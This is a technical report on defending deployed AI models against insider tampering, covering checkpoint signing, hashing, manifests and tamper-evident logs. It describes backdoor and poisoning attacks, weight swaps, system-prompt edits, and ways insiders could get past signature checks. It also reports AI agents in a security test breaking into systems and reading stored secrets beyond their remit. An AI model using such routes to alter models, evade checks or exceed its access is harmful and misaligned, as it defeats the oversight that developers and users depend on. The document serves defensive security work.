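# Protecting deployed AI models from unauthorized changes: signed weights, change logs, multi-party approval and hardware attestation

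## What counts as a change to a deployed model, and who can make one

A modern AI model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that a training process adjusts until the model gives useful output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Nobody writes the model's behaviour out as rules. A server combines the weights with a user's text to produce an answer, so a person who can replace or edit the weights can change what the model does for everyone who uses it. Safeguards against unauthorized changes are meant to limit that power to authorized people and to make any other use of it visible. Companies can use many methods from ordinary software security against outsiders. Insiders are harder to stop because they can use their legitimate access to carry out an attack.

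A deployed model consists of its weights, any adapters (small add-on sets of weights that adjust a base model for some purpose), a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before each conversation), a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), settings, and the serving code that runs it all. A change to any of these can change the answers users get.

### From training to serving

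A company building a chatbot begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public internet. Someone with no access to the company can interfere by publishing text and hoping that the company collects it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control which text survives filtering. The attack can still work. The report cites research at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

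The company then post-trains the model on smaller, mostly private datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Tampering at this stage usually requires inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne think it may succeed more often, because an insider can study the company's data filters and write examples that get past them. An attacker could also tamper with the training code at either stage.

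During training, the code periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, usually split across many files. Anyone with write permission to the storage can overwrite those files. Evaluators then load a checkpoint and test it. Someone could falsify the test results, or alter the files after testing so that the company ships different weights from the ones it tested.

At release, an engineer or an automated system selects the approved checkpoint and often converts it to a more compact number format so that it costs less to run. Because conversion normally rewrites the files, it is a convenient step for someone to slip in an unauthorized change. The selection may be set by a single line in a configuration file, and anyone who can edit that line can make the servers load different weights without altering the approved ones.

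Finally, servers copy the weights into memory and start answering users, but someone can still alter the weights at this stage. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that researchers at the security firm Eclypsium changed weights on a running Nvidia platform and greatly raised the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attack took under a minute, but it required network access to one of two support chips in the server, and certain security settings had to be off. Nvidia replied that strong memory protections block this route. A check that stops once the files have loaded would miss such a change.

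### Four kinds of change

An attacker at any of these points makes one of four kinds of change.

An attacker can swap the whole checkpoint by preparing a different model elsewhere and replacing the approved files with its files. Banerjee and Aarne single this out as a serious concern. The attacker has time to try the substitute against whatever tests the company is known to run, and needs access to the company's systems only while replacing the files.

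Editing some of the weights changes the approved model in place. Banerjee and Aarne rate this a lower priority because they consider it easy to spot. Their examples are setting many weights to zero, which leaves the zeros behind, and adding random noise, which makes the model's error rate jump compared with earlier checkpoints. Both are crude edits that suit an attacker who wants to damage a model better than one who wants to steer it. A small, targeted edit can pass ordinary tests.

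Corrupting a model's training leaves no forged file to find, because the company's own training run produces the poisoned checkpoint. The best-known allegation of insider tampering with training comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It claimed that he tampered with code in a model training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). Social media posts put the damage as high as $10 million (Fortune, 2024), but ByteDance said the interference affected one research project and no official ones. By ByteDance's account, an intern had enough access to disrupt training for weeks.

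An attacker can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights, for example by editing the system prompt. The clearest public cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 Grok briefly refused to use sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the system prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users noticed because xAI left the prompt open to view. Three months later Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI again blamed an unauthorized modification. By then xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it admitted that someone had "circumvented" it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company's remedies, quoted by VentureBeat, were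 to publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not modify them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Even perfectly protecting the weights would not have prevented either Grok incident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends the point to AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. An attacker can plant instructions in an agent's stored memory, plugins or prompts without changing the weights. The paper therefore recommends a cryptographic identity for the base model, adapters, tokenizer, prompt templates and runtime, and records of where the agent's memory and tools came from.

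### Integrity and confidentiality

Information security distinguishes confidentiality, which means keeping data secret, from integrity, which means keeping it authentic. For AI, Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom "from secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Integrity matters even when a company publishes its weights for anyone to download, because users still need to know that the copy they run is the one the company released.

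Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by purpose. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or slower, and they expect routine performance tests to catch most of it. Subversion makes a model serve the attacker, and they describe three grades of it. The first is a systematic political bias, which shows up whenever evaluators ask enough political questions. The second is a backdoor, which can stay dormant through testing and appear only in, say, a government codebase. The third and most serious is what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, where a model schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. They think current models lack the ability to do this but may acquire it soon.

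Most published work on protecting weights concerns theft rather than tampering. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the standard reference since 2024, covers how to stop various attackers from stealing them. Irregular, the security company that co-wrote it, published a summary under the same title that counts 38 distinct attack vectors and five security levels. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), deals with unauthorized disclosure of research methods. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that attackers may steal or alter weights, but all six of its controls for weights at the deployment stage list model theft among the threats they address, and tampering comes up only in passing. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity.

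The reason is probably partly commercial. Weights are expensive to produce and a rival can use a stolen copy immediately, whereas much of the harm from a covert modification falls on users. Recent American prosecutions of insiders also concern secrets. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes a former Google employee convicted in January 2026 of stealing confidential AI information on behalf of China, and an OpenAI engineer charged that October with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

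Only some defences against theft of model weights also protect against unauthorized changes. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic listed caps on how fast data can leave its network, change management, and a requirement that two people authorize certain actions. The caps hamper a thief who must move a very large file, but they don't stop an employee from overwriting that file in place. Encryption also doesn't stop an employee whose job requires the key from decrypting the weights, altering them and encrypting them again. Change management and two-person authorization apply to both theft and unauthorized changes.

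### Hashes and signatures

People can't compare hundreds of billions of weights by eye, so nearly every technical safeguard for integrity starts from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing any bit gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. "Hello" differs by a single bit, and its digest begins 185f8db3. The full digest is 64 characters long, and no known method can feasibly find a second file that matches a given digest.

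An attacker who can replace a checkpoint can often replace the digest stored beside it too, so whether a digest can be trusted depends on where it is kept. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the digest to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature was made for that digest with the matching private key.

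Suppose a release manager named Maria signs the digest of a tested checkpoint. If an engineer later swaps the files, the server computes a new digest, finds that it does not match Maria's signature, and can refuse to load the new files. The engineer could write the new digest into the records but could not produce Maria's signature for it. A bad checkpoint that Maria signed herself would still pass every check.

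Swapping a checkpoint and editing one weight in it look the same under this check, because either changes the digest. The check misses corrupted training, because Maria signs whatever the training produced. Banerjee and Aarne note that comparing digests during training does not help much either, because the weights change constantly and leave no stable value to compare against. The check also misses a rewritten system prompt, unless the company signs the prompt too.

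Sources disagree somewhat on how far ordinary software practice applies to models. An older Anthropic post on securing frontier models called producing and deploying a model "almost identical" to building and deploying software, and argued for applying existing software-security standards. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) likewise recommends signing and recording weights and training data, as is standard for software builds, so that platforms can verify which checkpoint they run. But it also observes that nobody can check weights entry by entry. A changed weight is just a different number, so a reviewer can't read it and object to it as they could with a changed line of code. The software analogy therefore seems right for custody of the files but much weaker for judging their contents.

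### Who could make the change

Banerjee and Aarne name four groups that might attack a model's integrity: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations. They consider nation-states the most likely and insiders moderately likely, and the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They leave out ordinary criminals because they think stealing weights or running ransomware pays better.

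"Insider" covers people with very different powers. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, which *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes, drew the line at access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no such access. It placed "sophisticated" insiders, who have it or can request it, outside the scope of that security level. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the old boundary excluded most of the people who could actually change a model. A finer division goes by what each insider can do:

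- An engineer with write access can alter checkpoints, training data or code in the course of ordinary work, but has no authority to release a model.
- An authorized approver can make a change official.
- An administrator of the safeguards runs the key storage, the logs or the permission system, and may be able to switch a check off or grant access to an accomplice.
- An executive can give orders to all of these people and often has the power to override controls.
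- Two colluding employees can satisfy a rule that exists precisely because one person might be dishonest.
- An AI agent with employee-like permissions writes code and starts jobs under an account of its own, and may act on a hijacker's instructions or on a goal that nobody gave it.

The agent belongs on the list because companies now give agents this kind of work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, and Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview treats poisoning the training data of future models as one pathway to harm. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models probably couldn't tamper with a successor, but events in July 2026 weaken that judgement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the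 AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and that they also breached OpenAI's own internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Stolen credentials can let an agent act with somebody else's permissions, though breaking into systems is not the same as planting a hidden goal in another model. After incidents with its own models, Anthropic is reducing the number of human and automated accounts that can reach model weights, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

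To constrain any of these insiders, a company needs trustworthy answers to four questions about the model it serves:

1. Which weights are these?
2. Who approved them?
3. How were they made?
4. Are they the ones running?

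## Signing checkpoints and checking them before they are loaded

A signature on a checkpoint lets a server check which weights it is about to load and who signed them. In practice a checkpoint is a directory containing weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which only work properly together. The example of Maria, the release manager, simplified this by treating the checkpoint as having one digest. If she signed each file separately, somebody could pair the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends a single signature over a manifest that lists all the files and their digests.

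CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is an industry body that maintains shared security tools, and its engineers released the signing software in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format separately from the software so that other tools could use it.

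### From files to a signed bundle

Signing a model in this format takes four steps:

1. The software hashes every file in the model's directory. It can hash a very large file in pieces. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* names SHA-256 and BLAKE2 as the available hash functions.
2. It writes the manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest, and puts it into one fixed layout. Without a fixed layout, two copies of the same list with different spacing would have different digests.
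3. It places the manifest inside a statement in a format called in-toto, which software companies already use to record facts about their builds. It then signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an envelope.
4. It adds the material a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves the result as one small file called a bundle. The model's own files stay as they were, so the method works with any model format.

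The software first confirms that the signature is valid and comes from an accepted signer. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. If any file doesn't match, the whole model fails the check. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that there is no sensible default for how to verify the signature, so whoever sets up the check must choose a method. They must also specify whose signature to accept, because anyone can make a valid signature in their own name, and a server that accepted any valid signature could load a model that an attacker had altered and signed.

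### A 400 GB example

A 400 GB checkpoint split into 80 files of 5 GB holds about 200 billion weights at two bytes each. Its manifest needs one entry per file. A SHA-256 digest takes 64 characters, a typical file name about 30, and the labels and punctuation roughly 35 more, so 80 entries come to about 10 KB. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on faster hashing, reports somewhat larger entries of about 316 bytes each (12 KB for 38 digests and 294 KB for 932). At that size the manifest would be about 25 KB, which is still tiny next to the 400 GB it covers.

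Suppose an engineer with write access to the storage flips one bit in the 37th file. The next server to load the model finds that the 37th digest is completely different and the other 79 match, so it stops loading. The mismatch shows which file changed, but not which of its 2.5 billion weights.

Rewriting the digest in the manifest would break Maria's signature. The engineer could sign the altered manifest under their own name, but the server would reject that valid signature because it isn't Maria's. To get the altered file loaded, the engineer has to sign as Maria or change the server's settings or its checking code.

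Estimates of how long the check takes vary. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models averaging 50 GB. At that rate, 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, the 400 GB checkpoint would take between two and a half and five minutes. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, took up to 26 seconds depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate they measured, 400 GB would take 20 minutes. Because every file has its own digest, a machine can hash several at once. Sixteen parallel processes would cut the 20 minutes to just over one minute, if the storage could deliver more than 5 GB per second.

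A delay of a few minutes is easy for a company to accept once per release, but OpenSSF wants users to check signatures each time they use a model, and a large service starts and restarts servers all day. The delay gives the people running the service a reason to skip the check or reuse an old result. Spoczynski and Melara warn that a saved result can become stale if somebody modifies the weights afterwards, and that an attacker may target the saved results themselves.

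### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

Anyone else who can sign as Maria can make an altered checkpoint pass the check. Traditionally, a company would create a private key and use it for years. Anyone who copied the key could sign as the company until the company found out and told every verifier to stop trusting the key.

The attack on the software company SolarWinds, which CoSAI cites as an example of this danger, better illustrates the danger of tampering before signing. The attackers tampered with the process that built the company's software, and SolarWinds then signed the infected update itself, so guarding the key more closely would not have helped.

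OMS also lets a company keep the key in a hardware device that signs without releasing the key. This prevents an insider from copying the key, but one with access to the device can still use it to sign.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate tied to that login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The software records the signature and certificate in a log, which the company can check for unexpected signatures. Verifiers can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

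This is an improvement against a former employee, because closing the employee's account ends their ability to sign, whereas a copied key keeps working. It does less against a current employee, or against someone who has stolen a current employee's login. The log doesn't prevent a rogue insider from signing a new model as the company's own, and it exposes the signature only if somebody is watching the log. Sigstore's announcement, which presents the log as a way to stop such an insider, therefore seems to claim too much.

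The signer can also be an automated job. On GitHub's build service, the identity in the certificate is the address of a workflow file on a particular branch of the code. No employee then needs to sign by hand, but anyone who can edit that file, or control which weights the job picks up, can obtain a signature in the job's name. A company that signs this way has to protect the workflow as carefully as a signing key.

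The identity may also reveal little about who was responsible. IBM's *Signature verification* gives "granite.preview@ibm.com" as the expected signer for its Granite models. An outsider learns that IBM signed the model but not which employee or system did it. To investigate an insider, IBM would need its own records of who could use that account.

### Hashing on the graphics processor

Standard signing software runs on a server's central processor (CPU), but large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Some systems save time by loading weights from storage straight into GPU memory. Checking those weights on the CPU requires an extra data transfer. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to hash the weights on the GPU as they arrive. They cite the ByteDance intern's sabotage as a reason to check models regularly, ideally before every use.

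Each step of an ordinary hash function depends on the previous one, but GPUs are fast because they do thousands of operations at once, so Sentry needs a different method. One option is a Merkle tree, in which Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block independently. It then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one digest, called the root, remains. Changing any bit of the weights changes the digest of its block and every digest above it, up to and including the root.

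Sentry's other option, a lattice hash, adds the block digests together. If h is the hash function and M₁ to Mₖ are the blocks, the result is

h(1, M₁) + h(2, M₂) + … + h(k, Mₖ),

where each 16-bit part of the total wraps round to zero when it passes 65,535. The GPU can add the terms in whatever order it finishes them. Each term includes the block's position, so an attacker can't rearrange the blocks without changing the total.

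Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with CPU hashing on five models. Hashing the weights in place in GPU memory was fastest in most settings. With Merkle trees on a workstation GPU, this method ran 11 times as fast as the CPU for GPT2 with the SHA-256 hash function, and 269 times as fast for GPT2-XL with SHA3. The gains for SHA-256 are smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. On a data-centre GPU, the method ran about 52 times as fast as the CPU for GPT2-XL with SHA-256. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory for that model, whereas copying the weights into one continuous block doubled the memory needed.

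These are good results, but the largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the number in the 400 GB example. A 400 GB checkpoint would also have to be spread over several GPUs. At some point, moving the data takes longer than hashing it. Spoczynski and Melara put the speed of a current link between a server's main memory and a GPU at 32 GB per second, so moving 400 GB over one link would take at least 12.5 seconds.

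Sentry can't simply replace the check in OMS either. The root of a Merkle tree differs from the SHA-256 digest of a file, even if the tree uses SHA-256 throughout, so the signer would have to include digests that Sentry can reproduce. Version 1.1.1 of the OMS software supports only files and pieces of files, and Red Hat mentions GPU hashing as a possible later addition. Sentry's model digest also covers only the weights, so the configuration and tokenizer would need a separate check.

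Sentry assumes that the attacker acts before the weights reach GPU memory and that the person running the check is honest. It would detect an engineer's changes to a file in storage, but an engineer who controls the server could turn it off.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs are more concerned with the time between checking a model and using it. If the CPU verifies a model and then copies it to a GPU, someone with access to the connection or to GPU memory could alter the weights after the check. Their design also builds Merkle trees on the GPU, and it would eventually put the check and the model inside one hardware-protected area, which depends on a future Intel feature. According to the paper, GPU hashing is available now, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification are not.

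Their speed claims are harder to assess than Sentry's. They say GPU hashing cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second figure implies more than 1,000 GB per second, about 30 times what they say the connection to the GPU can carry. It could therefore only apply to weights already in GPU memory.

Developers can also easily leave this interval open by accident. The paper's sample program for loading a model in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, reads the file to hash it and then opens the file again to load it. Somebody who replaced the file between the two reads would get unchecked weights into the model. A safer loader would keep the bytes it had hashed and load those.

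### Adapters and small updates

Companies usually fine-tune a model after signing it, compress it or make versions for particular customers, and each new version needs a new manifest and signature. In the 400 GB example, changing a single weight means rehashing one 5 GB file and signing again. A Merkle tree greatly reduces the hashing. The checkpoint has about 49 million blocks, so the tree has about 26 levels, and after one block changes, the software recomputes only the digests along one path to the root. This works only if the software has trustworthy copies of all the other digests. A server loading the files from untrusted storage still has to hash everything.

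Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer of a model. If a team says it retrained only the last few layers, a reviewer can confirm that the digests of the others haven't changed. This helps catch edits outside the agreed layers, but it doesn't show what the retrained layers do.

Adapters are harder to check because they change the model's behaviour while leaving the base weights as Maria signed them. Signing the adapter too helps, but two valid signatures don't show that anyone approved the combination. Suppose a research team makes an adapter that removes a model's refusals so that evaluators can study the underlying model, and signs it for internal use. An engineer could then attach it to the public model, and both signatures would pass. Spoczynski and Melara say that verification has to preserve the link between a base model and its adapters, and that current systems can't verify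 a model that a server assembles from several parts as it runs. A company could handle the simpler cases by signing a manifest that lists which base and adapter may be used together, and having the server reject any other pairing.

OMS doesn't yet have a tidy way to record how versions relate. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group and works on security at OpenAI, discussed the problem on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). The current format allows one kind of claim per file, so a model that has been converted many times could arrive with tens of signature files. The group wants version 2 to keep all the claims in one file. One proposal puts each signed claim on its own line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could then delete a line. An insider might delete an unwelcome test result and leave the favourable ones, whose signatures would still be valid.

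### What a valid signature proves

If a model passes the check under Maria's name, its files match the manifest exactly, and someone able to sign as Maria signed that manifest. The signature doesn't prove that Maria examined the model, that it was trained honestly or that it behaves safely. CoSAI agrees that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

A signer can add other claims to a signed statement, such as which data the model was trained on or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made these claims, but not that they are true. CoSAI says users can stop trusting anyone who makes false claims. This might deter a company that expects to publish models for years, but it is a much weaker deterrent for an employee who needs to lie only once.

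CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". If a company signs a backdoored model, the signature is good evidence that the model came from that company.

The timing of the signature also matters, because it protects only against later changes. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in NGC, its model catalogue, but CoSAI notes that an insider could have tampered with a model between the end of training and signing. If training ends on Monday and Maria signs on Friday, after the evaluators have finished, anyone with write access has four days to alter the files, and her signature will cover the altered version. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible and again at publication. Maria could then compare the two manifests. If the company compressed the model between the two signings, the digests of the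 weight files will differ for a legitimate reason, and she will need other evidence that nothing else changed.

A signature also stays valid after the company retires the model. An engineer who can edit the line that selects a checkpoint could point the servers to last year's release, which has a flaw the company has since fixed, or to a signed research version that was never meant for the public. Maria's signature would still pass the server's check. To prevent this, the server must also compare the checkpoint's digest with a reference value, the digest of the release approved for that service. The engineer must not be able to change that value.

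Pickle, an older format for saving models, carries a further risk because it can run code as soon as someone opens the file. Google (2025) lists this among the ways to compromise a model, along with edits to the weights and backdoors in the model's architecture. A valid signature on a pickle file shows who signed it but doesn't make its code safe to run. CoSAI suggests that companies can refuse the format, whoever signed the file.

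### What a weights-only signature leaves out

If Maria signs only the weight files, several other parts of the deployed model remain open to change:

- The system prompt, which was the target in the Grok incidents, usually lives in an application's settings, away from the weights.
- The chat template turns a conversation into the single stretch of text that the model reads. Someone who edits it can slip the same extra instruction into every conversation.
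- Adapters can alter the model's answers while the base weights keep their approved digests.
- Sampling settings control how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Bad values can make answers erratic, though they are a clumsy way to push a model towards a particular view.
- The serving code handles every question and answer. An engineer who can edit it can rewrite answers, send certain users to another model or remove the signature check.

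OMS can cover more than weights because it treats a model as a directory of files. Developers often store the chat template and default sampling settings beside the weights, so signing the whole directory protects those copies, although the serving code can still use different ones. Maruseac says the same library can, with almost no changes, sign datasets and the instruction files that guide AI agents. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes one such use, in which the company signs whole directories of instructions and scripts for agents.

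Serving code is harder to cover because it includes the code that performs the check. A company can sign the serving code too, but something outside the engineer's control must then verify that signature before the code starts. A team that changes its prompts several times a day will probably want to sign them automatically, and anyone who can edit a prompt will then get the edit signed without anyone else looking at it.

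Signing therefore constrains one of the insiders listed earlier, the engineer who can write to storage but can't sign. This works only if the server refuses to load a model that fails the check and the engineer can't change the accepted signer, the reference value or the checking code. Signing doesn't stop an authorized signer such as Maria, or somebody who persuades her to sign without looking.

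### Who signs and who checks in 2026

Publishers have made more progress on signing than users have on checking. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has worked with OpenSSF so that its upload software signs the model and its servers verify the signature. Signing at upload is convenient, but a model that was tampered with before upload will still get a valid signature. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and leaves users to run the check themselves.

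There is still no default signature check when somebody loads a model. Maruseac said in July 2026 that frameworks such as PyTorch "might" one day verify a model and stop if its signature failed. He also hoped that tools like Ollama, which download a model automatically the first time a user runs it, would add verification. He said Sigstore was still not used everywhere, which is why OMS continues to support traditional keys.

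In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, companies should "establish provenance before behavior". Under the guidance, a company should first use a signature to confirm that it has the file the publisher released, and only then test how the model behaves, because no amount of behavioural testing can establish what a file is. The requirement for unsigned models is fairly mild. A company can still use one, but should record its integrity as an open risk.

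Two recent experiments support putting the signature first. In one, the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to backdoor a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model was working as a coding agent and encountered its trigger, it handed over a project's credentials. The researchers thought that almost none of the tools companies now run would detect this. In the other, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. That would be about 80 MB in the 400 GB example. Checking the digest would reveal the change as readily as it reveals one flipped bit, while behavioural testers would have to come across the trigger to find the backdoor.

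In both cases, the signature helps only if the original publisher signed the model and the user checks for that publisher's name. It would not help if someone at the publisher planted the backdoor before signing. F5 Labs, another security company that Help Net Security quotes, has a similar concern about Chinese open-weight models. Their makers often don't disclose the training data, and users have no guarantee that the training process was sound.

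In all these examples, a publisher hands a model to somebody else. Inside an AI company, the same employees may train the model, maintain the storage and write the code that loads it. Such a company can use OMS to check every checkpoint before its servers use it, but it still has to make the check compulsory and prevent the people it is meant to constrain from tampering with it.

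## Logs that reveal altered or deleted records of model changes

Signatures protect each record separately, so they don't show whether an insider has deleted one. A tamper-evident log is a list of records built so that altering or deleting an old one creates a mismatch with earlier digests of the log. An insider can still damage the file, but someone who kept an earlier digest can detect the change.

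### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Whenever somebody adds an entry, the software computes

hₜ = H(entryₜ, hₜ₋₁),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and hₜ₋₁ is the digest computed for the previous entry. Each digest therefore depends on every entry before it.

Suppose a log has five entries, and the second records that an engineer named Tom replaced a checkpoint. Tom edits that entry to name a colleague instead. This changes the entry's digest, h₂, which is an input to h₃, so h₃, h₄ and h₅ change too. If Tom leaves the old digests in place, they no longer match the entries. If he recomputes them, which takes a fraction of a second, the log is consistent again but ends in a different h₅.

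Only somebody who kept the original h₅ where Tom couldn't reach it will notice. The same is true if Tom deletes the last two entries, because the remaining chain is valid and ends at h₃. A hash chain therefore doesn't protect the log from the people who can edit it until a copy of the latest digest, which is only 32 bytes long, is stored outside their control.

### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

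An auditor may have to recompute hundreds of thousands of digests to confirm that an old entry belongs to a chain of a million entries. A Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry builds over a model's weights, reduces that number to about twenty.

The best-known logs of this kind record website certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine. A certificate issuer can give one to an impostor, by mistake or because someone has broken into its systems. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they never requested. They note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

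For a log of four entries, the software hashes each entry to get the digests a, b, c and d. It then combines them in pairs:

- p = H(a, b)
- q = H(c, d)
- root = H(p, q)

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. For the third entry, the proof consists of d and p. An auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log. Doubling the number of entries adds one digest to the proof, so a proof in a log of n entries needs about log₂ n digests. A log of a million entries needs 20 digests per proof, or 640 bytes.

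A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the log grows from four entries to seven, and r is the digest of the three new ones. The new root is the hash H(old root, r), so an auditor who kept the old root needs only r to check the new root. If someone has altered the second entry in the meantime, they can't find a value of r for which H(old root, r) equals the altered log's root.

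The proof is longer when the old log doesn't fill a complete half of the tree. Laurie and colleagues give the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven, where the proof needs four digests (c, d, p and r). The auditor first confirms that H(p, c) gives the old root, then uses d and r to build the new one. For a log of n entries, the proof needs at most log₂ n, rounded up, plus one digests, which is 21 for a million entries.

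### What an entry should record

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that deployment logs record who approved a model, what testing took place and how the company intends the model to behave. An investigator would also need to know exactly which files changed and who asked for the change. A useful entry might therefore hold the following:

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the old manifest | Which release the change replaced |
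| Digest of the new manifest | Exactly which files went into service |
| Requester | Whose account asked for the change |
| Approvers and their signatures | Who agreed to this particular digest |
| Test results, with a digest of the full report | What the company knew at the time |
| Reason and intended behaviour | What the change was supposed to do |
| Time and service affected | Which users got the new version, and when |

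The old digest in each entry should match the new digest in the previous one, so a mismatch reveals an unlogged change. If one entry records a service moving from release A to release B, and the next records a move from C to D, somebody changed B to C without writing an entry.

The name in a log entry identifies an account, which someone else may be using with stolen credentials. If each approver signs the entry with a key held in a separate device, a stolen password alone isn't enough to forge an approval. The log's own software should also set the time of each entry, since a requester could otherwise backdate a change.

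### Models that update their own weights

A log with one entry per release suits a model that changes every few weeks. Some models keep learning while they serve users, so they have no fixed release to record. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a "Merkle Weight Chain" for them. Despite its name, it is a hash chain:

hₜ = H(Wₜ, hₜ₋₁, H(Bₜ)),

where Wₜ is the full set of weights after an update and Bₜ is the batch of data that produced it. Each digest thus ties the new weights to their predecessors and to the data. In a small test, Nagaraj built a ten-step chain, added 0.01 to the weights at step 3 and recomputed the rest. All eight digests from step 3 to step 10 changed.

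Nagaraj concludes that an outside validator needs to check only the last digest to certify the whole history. That is enough to detect a rewrite, but recomputing the chain requires every Wₜ, and Nagaraj calls storing them all infeasible. Ten versions of the 400 GB checkpoint would take 4 TB. If the formula used H(Wₜ) instead of Wₜ, a validator could check the chain from a short list of digests and fetch the weights only for suspect versions.

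Sending the validator an entry after every update would also be impractical, so Nagaraj's software sends one only when the model's behaviour has changed enough. The company and the validator agree on a fixed set of inputs. After each update, the software sums p log(p/p′) over the possible outputs for each input, where p and p′ are an output's probabilities before and after the update. It sends an entry when the running total passes a threshold. Over 500 updates, a model that didn't learn produced no entries, one that learned slowly produced 29, and one that learned quickly produced 128.

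The threshold suits a validator who wants to know how much a model has drifted, but it is a poor way to catch an insider. A backdoor leaves answers to ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so planting one might not trigger an entry. Nagaraj proves that every behavioural test, however fine, misses some changes to the weights because they are too small, so the log can't replace periodic audits of the model itself. The entries also have no field for a requester, an approver or a reason. The experiments used a classifier with 24 weights, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show that the system would work on a large language model.

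For a model that changes only when employees change it, a company can avoid the problem by logging every change, whatever its measured effect.

### Changes that never reach the log

The easiest way to hide a model change is to never log it, and a Merkle tree can't reveal that an entry was never written.

A company can close this gap by having its servers require an inclusion proof, which shows that the log contains an entry with the manifest's digest. The server checks this proof after the usual signature check. Tom can still overwrite the files in storage, but the server won't load them until he has logged the change.

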